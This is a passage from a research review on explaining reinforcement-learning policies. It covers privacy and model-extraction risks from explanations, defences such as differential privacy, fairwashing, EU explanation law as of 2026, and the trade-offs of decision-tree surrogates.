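| Extraction | Classifier of small photographs | 81% accuracy after 20 million queries | 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries |
| Membership inference | Classifier of brain-wave recordings | 58% accuracy | 77% accuracy |

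The two extraction studies used gradients, and the third, a preprint, used counterfactuals. Counterfactuals have also allowed researchers to recover some decision trees exactly.

Other results are much weaker, or harder to attribute to the explanation. One membership attack on credit data used the distance between each record and its counterfactual. It found 5.13 per cent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. If an attacker checked 1,000 records, 100 of them from the training data, the attack would flag about 5 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so most of its flags would be wrong. In several tests on two other data sets, it did little better than guessing.

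A stronger attack on image classifiers used attributions to decide which parts of an image to alter. It identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others. In the same example, that means 2 to 4 images flagged correctly and about one flagged wrongly. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from the method of altering the images.

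Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe. Allana and colleagues cite evidence that better attributions leak more about membership, which would put privacy and accuracy in direct conflict. Oksuz and colleagues accept that this happens but deny that it is a general rule. They argue that the risk depends on whether the explanation preserves the particular information an attack needs. For example, smoothed gradients helped attackers copy some image classifiers but were less useful against a harder one. In their earlier work on extraction, 100 queries produced a close copy of a simple medical classifier, while pixel-by-pixel explanations of images were of no real use.

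A readable summary of a model is not necessarily safer to release than the model itself. One of the studies found that a surrogate for a whole classifier can reveal more about training-set membership than the classifier does. An auditor might well ask for such a summary.

### What an observer can learn from a policy

Nearly all this evidence comes from classifiers. Oksuz and colleagues report that most of it concerns tabular and image data, with little on sequential data, and none of the targets in their tables is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The difference between classifiers and policies matters here because anyone in the building can watch the robot act, and each run provides hundreds of related actions.

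Researchers showed some time ago that recordings of a policy's behaviour can help someone find its weak points. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, recorded three policies on Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, each trained with a different algorithm. They trained copies on 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 recorded steps, followed by some practice in the same environment. They then looked for tiny changes to the input that altered a copy's action and tried them on the original. The table gives the average number that also altered the original's action in a run of 500 steps:

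| Recorded steps | DQN policy | A2C policy | PPO2 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

The copies hadn't finished training, so a copy can reveal weak points before it performs well. But the observer in this experiment had real advantages, including a replica of the environment and the ability to see the rewards. A test with random changes of the same size would show how much the copying contributed.

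Copying a policy's performance can be harder. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), which also used Cart Pole, a copy matched the original's reward when the copier used the same family of training algorithm, but never did in a test with a different family. A data sheet that names the algorithm might therefore help a competitor. A more recent survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that extraction attacks on such policies "remain limited" compared with attacks on classifiers, although newer methods can copy a policy through queries alone.

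Observers can also infer a policy's goal. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) tested an earlier method for disguising an agent's reward. An observer needed only 10 runs to infer a reward function so accurate that a policy trained on it earned almost as much reward as the best possible policy. Reward decomposition makes this inference unnecessary. If the explanation lists a 12-point penalty for a one-minute journey, a reader can calculate that the designers set a penalty of 0.1 points per half second.

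The strongest recent evidence on membership, meaning whether an example was in the training data, comes from robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such policies on half of a set of recorded demonstrations and tested whether an attacker could tell the two halves apart. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack rates a training example as more likely to be training data than an example from the other half, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

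An attacker can test whether a record was used to train the model OpenVLA by comparing the robot's chosen action with the recorded one. This test had an average AUC of 0.92 and identified 70 per cent of the training examples at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 records were training examples, the attacker would flag 70 correctly and 9 wrongly. Measuring how smoothly the robot moved over a whole run gave an AUC above 0.99.

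The attacker in these tests already has the camera images and the instruction, so the attack confirms that a recording was in the training data but doesn't reconstruct it. Peng and colleagues point out that developers often make many training passes over small collections of recordings, which makes the models easier to attack. The attacks didn't use explanations. When an attack that uses only the model's actions is nearly perfect, an explanation can add very little to it, and removing the explanation wouldn't protect anyone from the attack.

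A language-model agent's written reasoning may leak information. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) cites Tao and colleagues, who argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning has more stable and less varied reasoning on examples it was rewarded on. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, warns that an agent that displays its explanation as it writes may reveal estimates and probabilities before anyone can redact them. If the hospital's agent types "Ward 3, because the overdose patient..." on a public screen, deleting the sentence a second later doesn't undo the disclosure.

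### What defences protect, and what they cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A method M has this property if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set of possible results S. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, including someone's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 per cent. With ε at 1, the probability can rise to 2.7 times what it was, and with ε at 5, to 148 times.

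The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise, and how much harm the noise does depends on what the explanation is about. Suppose the hospital adds standard noise to the head count in each message, with ε = 1, to protect the people in the corridor. The typical error is one person. If four people were there, the message would show three or fewer about 30 per cent of the time, giving a false reason for going round. But if the hospital publishes how many people stepped aside in a month, counting each person once, an error of one hardly matters when the total is 400.

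Repeated answers weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. Ten noisy head counts, which the robot could produce in five seconds, have a combined ε of 10. That allows a factor of about 22,000, which gives no real protection. Allana and colleagues describe a method that keeps the total ε lower by reusing earlier explanations.

Developers can also apply the noise during training. An explanation computed only from a privately trained network then can't weaken the guarantee for people in the training records. This doesn't protect today's patients, or the recorded situations that an attribution method uses to fill in hidden inputs. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the policy either. These are some of the effects that the two reviews report, mostly for classifiers:

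| Defence | What it mainly protects | Reported effect and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Training records | Less membership leakage, but sometimes substantial damage to accuracy and explanations |
| Clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations | Training records | 46.5 to 95% less leakage, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3% |
| Differentially private counterfactuals | The model | Copying becomes about as hard as without counterfactuals, but their quality falls |
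| Small alterations to explanations | The model | The attack's accuracy changes by at most 0.65 percentage points |
| Noise in the model's confidence scores | Training records | Attacks that use explanations still reach an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 |

The last two rows show why Oksuz and colleagues find no defence uniformly effective. Visibly altering an explanation can leave its useful structure intact, and protecting the confidence scores does little when the explanation leaks the same information. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano obtained the counterfactual result by adding noise while training the program that generates the counterfactuals.

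Averages can also hide which patients are harmed most. Oksuz and colleagues report that people with unusual records tend to be the easiest to identify, and Allana and colleagues report that noise can reduce the fidelity of explanations more for minority groups. The patients who most need protection may therefore get the least faithful explanations.

*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a private version of a common method for training policies and reports a limited effect on performance at realistic values of the privacy parameter ε. This result concerns the policy's return, not the quality of explanations. The paper describes private reinforcement learning as a neglected area.

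A simpler way to protect privacy is to give less detail. "The ward was busy" reveals less than "there were four people" and serves a porter just as well, but it won't help a developer who suspects that the robot is miscounting. For counterfactuals taken from real records, a hospital can use k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Allana and colleagues cite a study in which k-anonymity worked only where there were many similar records, and the real level of privacy didn't rise in proportion to k.

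Query limits slow down anyone who has to ask a system many questions. They protect less when explanations make each answer more informative. An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts, and the limits don't stop someone from watching the system in person without querying it.

Making the behaviour itself less informative could hinder such an observer. Behzadan and Hsu propose that a policy choose at random among actions whose Q-values are within a set tolerance of the best. (Their printed algorithm reverses the inequality and would admit the bad actions instead.) At the crowded junction, going round is worth 7, waiting 6.9 and going through 6. With a tolerance of 0.5, the robot would pick between going round and waiting every half second. On average it would wait once and lose 0.1 points, but an observer would still see that it never goes through. With a tolerance above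 1, it would go through half the time, and its expected return would fall to 6.45.

*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) describes training several near-optimal policies together so that their demonstrations are useless to anyone trying to copy them. All these methods have a drawback for explanation, because making a robot harder for a competitor to predict probably makes it harder for the porter to predict too.

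Role-based access avoids this conflict by giving each person only the information their task requires. The porter gets a short message about the current delivery, and the patient in Ward 5 gets an answer that doesn't describe anyone in Ward 3. Allana and colleagues suggest that developers investigate faults with artificial cases that resemble the real one. The hospital must apply the same limits to stored explanations, encrypt them, record who opens them and delete them once nobody needs them. These controls address secondary disclosure, which noise in the training process can't prevent, but they rely on staff not passing on what they are allowed to see.

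### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

An explanation that exposes a weak point to an attacker can also expose it to an engineer. Suppose a robot stops at a reflection in a shiny floor and explains, "Waiting for the person by the door." Someone who wants to keep the robot out of a corridor could learn from this that a shiny floor will stop it, and a developer could learn that the camera mistakes reflections for people. Shefin and colleagues' policy graph similarly marks risky situations, which are both the best places to attack and the first ones to repair.

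According to Allana and colleagues, explanations can help defenders find errors in the input, check that a privacy measure works, and identify inputs that are closely linked to someone's identity, so that developers can remove them. Peng and colleagues note that even membership inference has a legitimate use, because it could show whether a company trained its robot on recordings it had no permission to use.

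Withholding explanations also protects less than it seems to. Attackers can derive their own explanations, and Behzadan and Hsu found weak points without explanations, using recorded behaviour and a replica of the environment. A hospital that withholds explanations may therefore hinder its own auditor, who has limited time and money, more than a determined attacker.

The argument for disclosure depends on whether the defender can repair the fault before someone exploits it. A developer can retrain a camera system, but that may take weeks, during which every robot of the same model is exposed. Some weaknesses can't be removed. A robot that gives way to people will always stop for anyone who stands in front of it, and a version that didn't would be dangerous. Publishing an explanation of that behaviour adds little risk, because any visitor can discover it in a few seconds.

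When a fault is hard to find but fixable, the order of disclosure matters more than the amount. The hospital could immediately send the developer the full attribution for the reflection, warn the porters that the robot may stop at that door for no good reason, and publish the details after the repair passes its tests.

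## What do ethics and law require of an explanation?

A hospital that controls who sees an explanation can also choose which true explanation to give, and can thereby lead the patient in Ward 5 to blame the nurse instead of the agent. The ethical and legal question is what the hospital owes the patient beyond a true explanation.

### What ethics adds to accuracy

A dosing policy might predict a 30 per cent risk of death with one dose and 32 per cent with another. If either estimate could be wrong by five percentage points, telling the patient that the first dose lowers their risk overstates what is known, even though it matches the policy's estimates. An honest explanation includes the margin of error or a statement that the policy found no clear difference.

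A provider manipulates people when it picks an explanation for its effect on their choices rather than for what they need to know, even if every word of the explanation is true. For example, a provider that shows doctors only the reasons in favour of each recommended dose is relying on the explanation sounding plausible, and may increase doctors' overreliance on the system.

Explanations can also be better for some people than for others. Suppose a surrogate matches the dosing policy for 95 per cent of the patients in a group of 900, but for only 60 per cent in a group of 100. Its overall fidelity is 91.5 per cent, yet people in the smaller group are eight times as likely to get a false account of their treatment. A hospital could equalize the two figures by giving everybody worse explanations, so it makes more sense to set a minimum for every group. (Equally good explanations don't make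 a policy fair. A surrogate can show with perfect fidelity that a policy gives one group too little medicine.)

To have a real chance to object, a patient has to hear the reason for a decision while somebody can still change it, and she has to know who that person is. Even a perfect explanation, if it comes after the dose, gives her grounds for a complaint but can't undo the dose.

Somebody must also be accountable for the decision. Sun and colleagues consider a decision to allocate a ventilator accountable if it is based on a comparison of the likely consequences of using and not using the machine. Past cases can supply that comparison, but the hospital must still name a person who can apologize, pay compensation or change the policy.

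### How to make an unfair policy look fair

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a provider could hide an unfair model's discrimination behind a surrogate, in this case a short list of rules that imitates the model. A program searches through many such lists and scores each on how often it agrees with the model and how equally it treats different groups. The provider then publishes a list that does well on both. On data about incomes and about reoffending, the researchers found lists that agreed closely with an unfair model but looked fairer than the model was.

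Suppose the hospital's agent handles 500 requests from the new wing and 500 from the old one. It delivers within ten minutes for 60 per cent of the new wing's requests and 40 per cent of the old wing's. A rule that predicts delivery within ten minutes for 50 per cent of each wing's requests looks perfectly fair, but it needs to disagree with the agent on only 50 requests per wing. The rule can therefore hide the gap between the wings and still have a fidelity as high as 90 per cent.

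A small group is even easier to hide. If the old wing makes only 100 of the 1,000 requests, a rule can predict 60 per cent for both wings by getting 20 requests wrong, and its fidelity can reach 98 per cent. (These are the best results the supplier could hope for. A short, readable rule may not achieve them.)

An auditor can catch this by measuring fidelity separately for each group. In the second example, fidelity is 100 per cent in the new wing and 80 per cent in the old one, and all 20 errors make the agent appear to treat the old wing better than it does. But the auditor must obtain the agent's real decisions and think to compare the two wings, and a single patient can do neither.

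### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that people mostly demand explanations when their interests conflict with the provider's, as when a bank has refused them a loan. The provider then wants an explanation that the customer can't contest. Post hoc methods make such an explanation easy to produce, because the result depends on the method, its settings and the reference cases, and for a complicated model nobody can identify one correct explanation. The hospital robot's head count, for example, scored 6 with one filler and 3 with another. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations can't provide the transparency the law is meant to achieve.

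Some explanations can be checked for correctness. A counterfactual explanation describes how the policy would have acted on a different input, so rerunning the policy on that input can reveal a false one. But this check doesn't stop a provider from choosing whichever true counterfactual is most convenient.

A regulator could remove that choice by fixing the method, settings and reference cases before any dispute arises, or by letting the recipient choose which changes to test. A determined provider might train its policy to look good under the fixed method, so the regulator would have to keep some test cases secret. An interpretable policy also leaves the provider less choice, because the rule in the explanation is the one that controls the robot, though the provider must still prove that the robot runs that rule.

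Bordt and colleagues are right that a provider in a dispute shouldn't choose its own explanation. This is a good reason to let somebody else choose, but post hoc methods can still be useful when somebody else does. Their argument also has little force where nobody's interests conflict. A developer looking for a fault in her own policy wants the truth about it, and an attribution can help her find the fault.

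### Three conditions for a truthful explanation

Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, worry about the same conflict. In their example, a bank uses illegally obtained information to refuse a customer, then gives her a plausible reason that fits everything she knows. She could take the bank to court, but has no idea that she should. They propose three conditions for truthful explanations of policies:

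- Proactivity: the explanation describes what may follow from the action, including the worst, best and likely outcomes. This takes some model that can predict them.
- Risk attitudes: the explanation allows for whether the people involved avoid risk, seek it or don't mind it. Most research assumes that they don't mind it.
- Epistemological constraints: the explanation takes into account the limits of the information and computation behind the decision.

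The first two conditions would change what the hospital says about the crowded junction. "Going round is worth 7 and going through is worth 6" compares only averages. If each of the four people independently has a 30 per cent chance of having to step aside, going through earns 12 points 24 per cent of the time, 7 points 41 per cent of the time, and 2 points or fewer 35 per cent of the time. Going round earns 8 points if the robot meets nobody and 3 if it meets one person. Someone willing to gamble might prefer to go through, while a ward manager who wants to avoid the worst disturbances has more reason to go round than the averages show.

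Under the third condition, the hospital would have to add that the robot has rarely gone through a busy ward, so its estimate is based on few trials. Krajna and colleagues want such limits disclosed because a provider can exploit them. A policy might choose an action for its harmful long-term effects, while the explanation gives an innocent short-term reason for it. A provider could also pretend that the policy hadn't predicted the harm.

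The paper illustrates the conditions with the problem of finding the shortest path through a network. When nothing is uncertain, the explanation can show the chosen path, the best alternatives and a proof that none is shorter. When travel is uncertain, it can show many simulated journeys and the spread of their lengths. When an opponent can slow the traveller, the simulations include the opponent's best responses.

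These examples assume an algorithm that solves the problem exactly, so the third condition hardly matters in them. It matters most for approximate methods such as trained networks, which the paper leaves to later research. Krajna and colleagues don't report testing their proposal on people either.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law with safeguards authorizes, or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved"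 in decisions covered by Article 22.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people do have a right to an explanation, since they can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

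The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert working for a court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that produce the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

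The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the agency from explaining. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

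That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, so the provider can still choose which change to mention. The words "actually applied" offer more protection. A surrogate is a rule that the provider didn't apply, so explaining decisions with one creates a legal risk wherever it differs from the real policy.

CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation she received contradicted the refusal. A fairwashed explanation would have matched the refusal and given her no sign of a problem. The Court did not require the agency to give her enough information to verify the explanation herself, so in practice an authority or a court may have to do it.

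Enforcing the right to an explanation can also take a long time. CK had a right to an explanation about a phone contract, and an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years later, in February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### Can a company refuse because of trade secrets?

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of the hospital robot's network could qualify, but not the route it takes through a public corridor.

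Austria had a rule that generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

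This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because someone with no stake in the dispute sees the real system. It works only if the authority has staff who can test a policy, not just read a description of it.

### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026?

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but a law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed most of them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

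| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | An explanation for a person affected by a significant, solely automated decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough transparency for the organization using the system to interpret its output, with instructions | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
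| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, for the affected person, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but probably has no effect yet |

Article 13 requires instructions for the hospital rather than the patient. Where appropriate, these must give the system's performance for particular groups, which would help to reveal unequal treatment. Article 14 covers the people who supervise the system, who must be able to watch for overreliance on it.

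Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives rights to affected people. It is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output as well as fully automated ones. However, it applies only to uses listed in Annex III.

The Omnibus left Article 86 unchanged, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market by that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. This limit weakens the argument that Article 86 can already operate because it needs only the existing list in Annex III. People therefore can't count on getting an Article 86 explanation in December 2026.

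The exemption for older systems could last a long time because, according to the Council of the European Union, it also covers new units of an existing model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How long a learned policy stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design.

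An older and narrower rule in the United States, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It doesn't cover decisions outside credit, such as medical ones.

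### Where would a patient have a right to an explanation?

| Decision | Explanation under the GDPR? | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy recommends a dose and a doctor decides | Only if the doctor relies on it heavily | No, unless Annex III lists the use |
| A policy sets the dose by itself | Yes | No, unless Annex III lists the use |
| The robot picks a corridor | No | No |
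| The agent picks the first ward | Possibly | Probably not |

When a doctor makes the final decision about a dose, the decision doesn't appear to be solely automated. But Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it. If a court extended this to medicine, the patient's right would depend on how heavily doctors rely on the recommendations. The doctors in the simulated ward, who stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, seem to have used their own judgement. A hospital where doctors accept nearly every recommended dose without reviewing it would have a weaker case that its decisions aren't solely automated.

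A policy that sets doses by itself would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the dose matters to the patient's health. Because the policy uses health data, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it would need suitable safeguards in both cases. An unconscious patient can't consent, so in intensive care the hospital would probably need such a law.

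Under the AI Act, software that recommends doses is usually a medical device. If it needs an outside assessment, then from August 2028 Articles 13 and 14 will help the doctors who use it. Article 86 does not give patients a right to an explanation of its recommendations, because medical devices come under Annex I. The article does cover emergency triage systems, which are listed in Annex III, so a patient could one day have a right to know why a program gave her low priority, but not why another program chose her dose.

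The robot's choice of corridor doesn't create a right to an explanation, because stepping aside for a robot is not a legal or similarly significant effect. If the camera recorded a patient, she can still ask for a copy of the images of her, as long as providing it doesn't harm the rights of other people in them.

The robot probably counts as machinery. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add matching safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, so they should help the porter who supervises the robot, but they don't have to include anything like Article 86 for people the robot passes.

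The order in which the agent serves the wards is the hardest case. If the agent weighs individual patients' records, no member of staff reviews its choice, and the delay leaves someone in serious pain, Article 22 may well apply. If it works only from a list of ward numbers, the patient in Ward 5 may have no right to an explanation, although she waits just as long. Where the right exists, the hospital's explanation has to mention the order of the list, because that order was part of the procedure actually applied. Repeating the agent's sentence about urgency isn't enough.

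## What should be given up when the requirements conflict?

The Court of Justice requires an explanation to be concise and to describe the procedure actually applied. Doing both can be hard for a large policy. A decision tree that reproduces nearly all of a network's choices may have over a thousand leaves (end points, each with an action), while a tree that fits on one page reproduces fewer of those choices.

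### How much does a shorter tree lose?

Some decision trees can be shortened without changing their behavior. If both branches below a test lead to the same action, an engineer can replace the test with that action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did this to every tree they trained, and one with a limit of 32 leaves ended up with 29.

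Further cuts change what the tree does. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measured the effect on trees that imitate trained networks. Their main method runs the tree, counts how often it reaches each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return has dropped too far, the method puts the nodes back, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. These are some of the trees it produced for landing a simulated spacecraft:

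| Leaves | Return, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, so performance doesn't fall steadily as a tree gets smaller. Luck may explain part of the difference, because the returns varied widely (the 32-leaf tree averaged 206 points, with a spread of 91). Rarely visited nodes can also be important. Crowded wards account for only 5 per cent of the hospital robot's decisions, so the tests for them would be among the first removed. The check on return protects those tests only if the reward reflects the harm.

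Ringer and Tokic report return but not fidelity, and studies that report high fidelity tend to use very large trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained trees to imitate the networks controlling teams of five to seven drones, and the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of test situations. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 leaves with a limit of 15 levels and about 4,200 with a limit of 20. Fidelity was only 78.2 per cent when the inputs were raw positions, speeds and sensor readings, and it rose by almost 20 points when the researchers supplied features such as the distance to the nearest target. The reader then has to learn what the 32 to 38 features in each tree mean.

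A bigger surrogate can also be less faithful. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to reroute electricity, then imitated it with a single tree of 100 leaves and with a forest of 100 trees and about 95,000 leaves. The single tree agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test situations, compared with 63.3 per cent for the forest. The researchers had recorded three randomly sampled choices from the network for each situation, and they suspect that the forest blended the contradictory examples while the small tree picked out the most common choice.

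How short an explanation needs to be depends on how much of it someone has to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the effort of following one decision separately from that of reading the whole policy. In a balanced tree, reaching one decision takes ten tests if the tree has 1,024 leaves and five if it has 32. Pruning the larger tree to 32 leaves halves the reading for a porter who looks up a single action, and cuts it by 97 per cent for an auditor who reads everything.

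### Imitating the agent or doing its job

The share of the network's return that a tree earns is the right score if the tree will land the spacecraft, but not always if it is meant to explain how the network does so. Suppose the hospital robot's network waits three minutes behind a parked bed when it should go round. A surrogate that corrects this mistake drives better than one that copies it, but imitates the network less accurately.

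Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, a term from earlier research on classifiers. A surrogate can't maximize both fidelity and accuracy unless the original model is perfect. If the aim is to understand the network, a surrogate that performs better than the network is a bad result, because it can hide the network's faults from a developer who reads the corrected rule.

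Bewley argues that the conflict is worse for agents than for classifiers. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but an agent has no list of correct actions. Researchers therefore judge an agent by its return, which can be the same for very different policies. An agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so one disagreement can lead to many more. In Bewley's earlier experiments with car-driving policies, medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest, even though the largest were over 99.9 per cent accurate on test data.

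Later experiments also show that a surrogate's agreement with the original policy can be a poor guide to how well it plays. On a StarCraft II map with eight soldiers on each side, Liu and colleagues tested five surrogates that agreed with the original policy between 76.5 and 79.1 per cent of the time. They won between 0.7 and 78.8 per cent of their games. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man with 82.9 per cent fidelity that played badly, and one for another game, Road Runner, with 54.7 per cent fidelity that outscored the original policy.

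The power grid tree performs better than the network but is doubtful as an explanation of it. The tree earned 23.3 per cent more reward and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with the network's 37. But the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected, so an engineer who used the tree to find out what the network responds to would get the wrong answer.

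Some projects still mix the two aims. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a tree with at most seven levels to explain a balancing controller. The paper monitors how well the tree agrees with the controller, but its main test is whether the tree, used in the controller's place, can keep the system balanced for 1,000 steps in 50 consecutive trials.

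A poor surrogate can improve in both fidelity and performance for some time before the two aims conflict. On a smaller StarCraft II map, Liu and colleagues' tree had a fidelity of 89.3 per cent, against 66.0 for VIPER's, and a win rate of 87.7 per cent, against 77.8. Bewley's claim that there is no coherent halfway point between the two aims is true of the final choice but too strong as a description of training.

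Another option is to match how often the tree and the network take each action in each situation. A perfect match would make the two policies identical, but a tree short enough to read usually can't achieve one, and Bewley points out that a closer match doesn't reliably improve either fidelity or return. A hospital that will keep the network should therefore judge the tree by its fidelity, and one that will use the tree to make decisions should judge it by its return.

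### Replacing the network with a readable policy

If the tree controls the robot, there is no network for it to misdescribe. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Bewley cites, made the best-known case for this approach in 2019, writing mainly about high-stakes predictions. She argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. People who rely on such an explanation can't tell which parts are wrong. She also denied that readable models are usually less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful, simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones, and being able to read a model helps people find errors in the data.

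Her first argument works best against surrogates. A counterfactual that an engineer has checked by rerunning the policy can be entirely true, although it covers only one decision. The argument that readers can't locate the errors applies more widely, since a patient or a porter can seldom check an explanation.

In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for policies, arguing that heat maps can mislead people about why an agent acts, whereas readable rules let developers find and correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal. They concede that trees trained to imitate networks tend to grow large, and that methods for training readable policies directly can be unstable. Researchers have pursued both approaches, and Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable from the start and 34 on surrogates.

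The usual objection is that a readable policy performs worse. Recent comparisons put very different figures on the loss:

| Study | Readable policies | Compared with networks |
|---|---|---|
| Vos and Verwer | Trees with up to 16 leaves, on 17 small tasks | Better on 4 tasks, level on 2, worse on 11 |
| Kohler and colleagues (2025) | About 40,000 small policies of several kinds | Nearly always level on simple control tasks, worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games |
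| Ringer and Tokic | Trees with up to 1,024 leaves, on 10 tasks | Level on a swimming robot, 56% of the return on a running one, 46% on a walking one |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | A tree with 100 leaves, on a small power grid | 23% more reward |

On seven of the 11 small tasks where Vos and Verwer's best tree did worse than the best network, the shortfall was under 8 per cent. But a slightly harder task can need a much bigger tree. Keeping a pole upright on a cart took only 4 leaves, while swinging the pole up from a hanging position took 64 according to one part of the paper and at least 128 according to another.

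Some of the networks that the trees outperformed were weak. Dmitruka and Freivalds say their network was only partly trained. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 on one version of the spacecraft task and its network only 149, but a different network scored 262 on a closely related version. The trees' lower scores on walking and running robots are more worrying, because those trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, were also hardly readable.

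Training the tree directly may reduce the loss. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) adjust an ordinary tree throughout training, which avoids the loss from converting a network or a "soft" tree into an ordinary one. Their trees averaged 50 nodes, compared with about 1,000 for VIPER's, and reportedly performed about as well as networks in most of the test environments.

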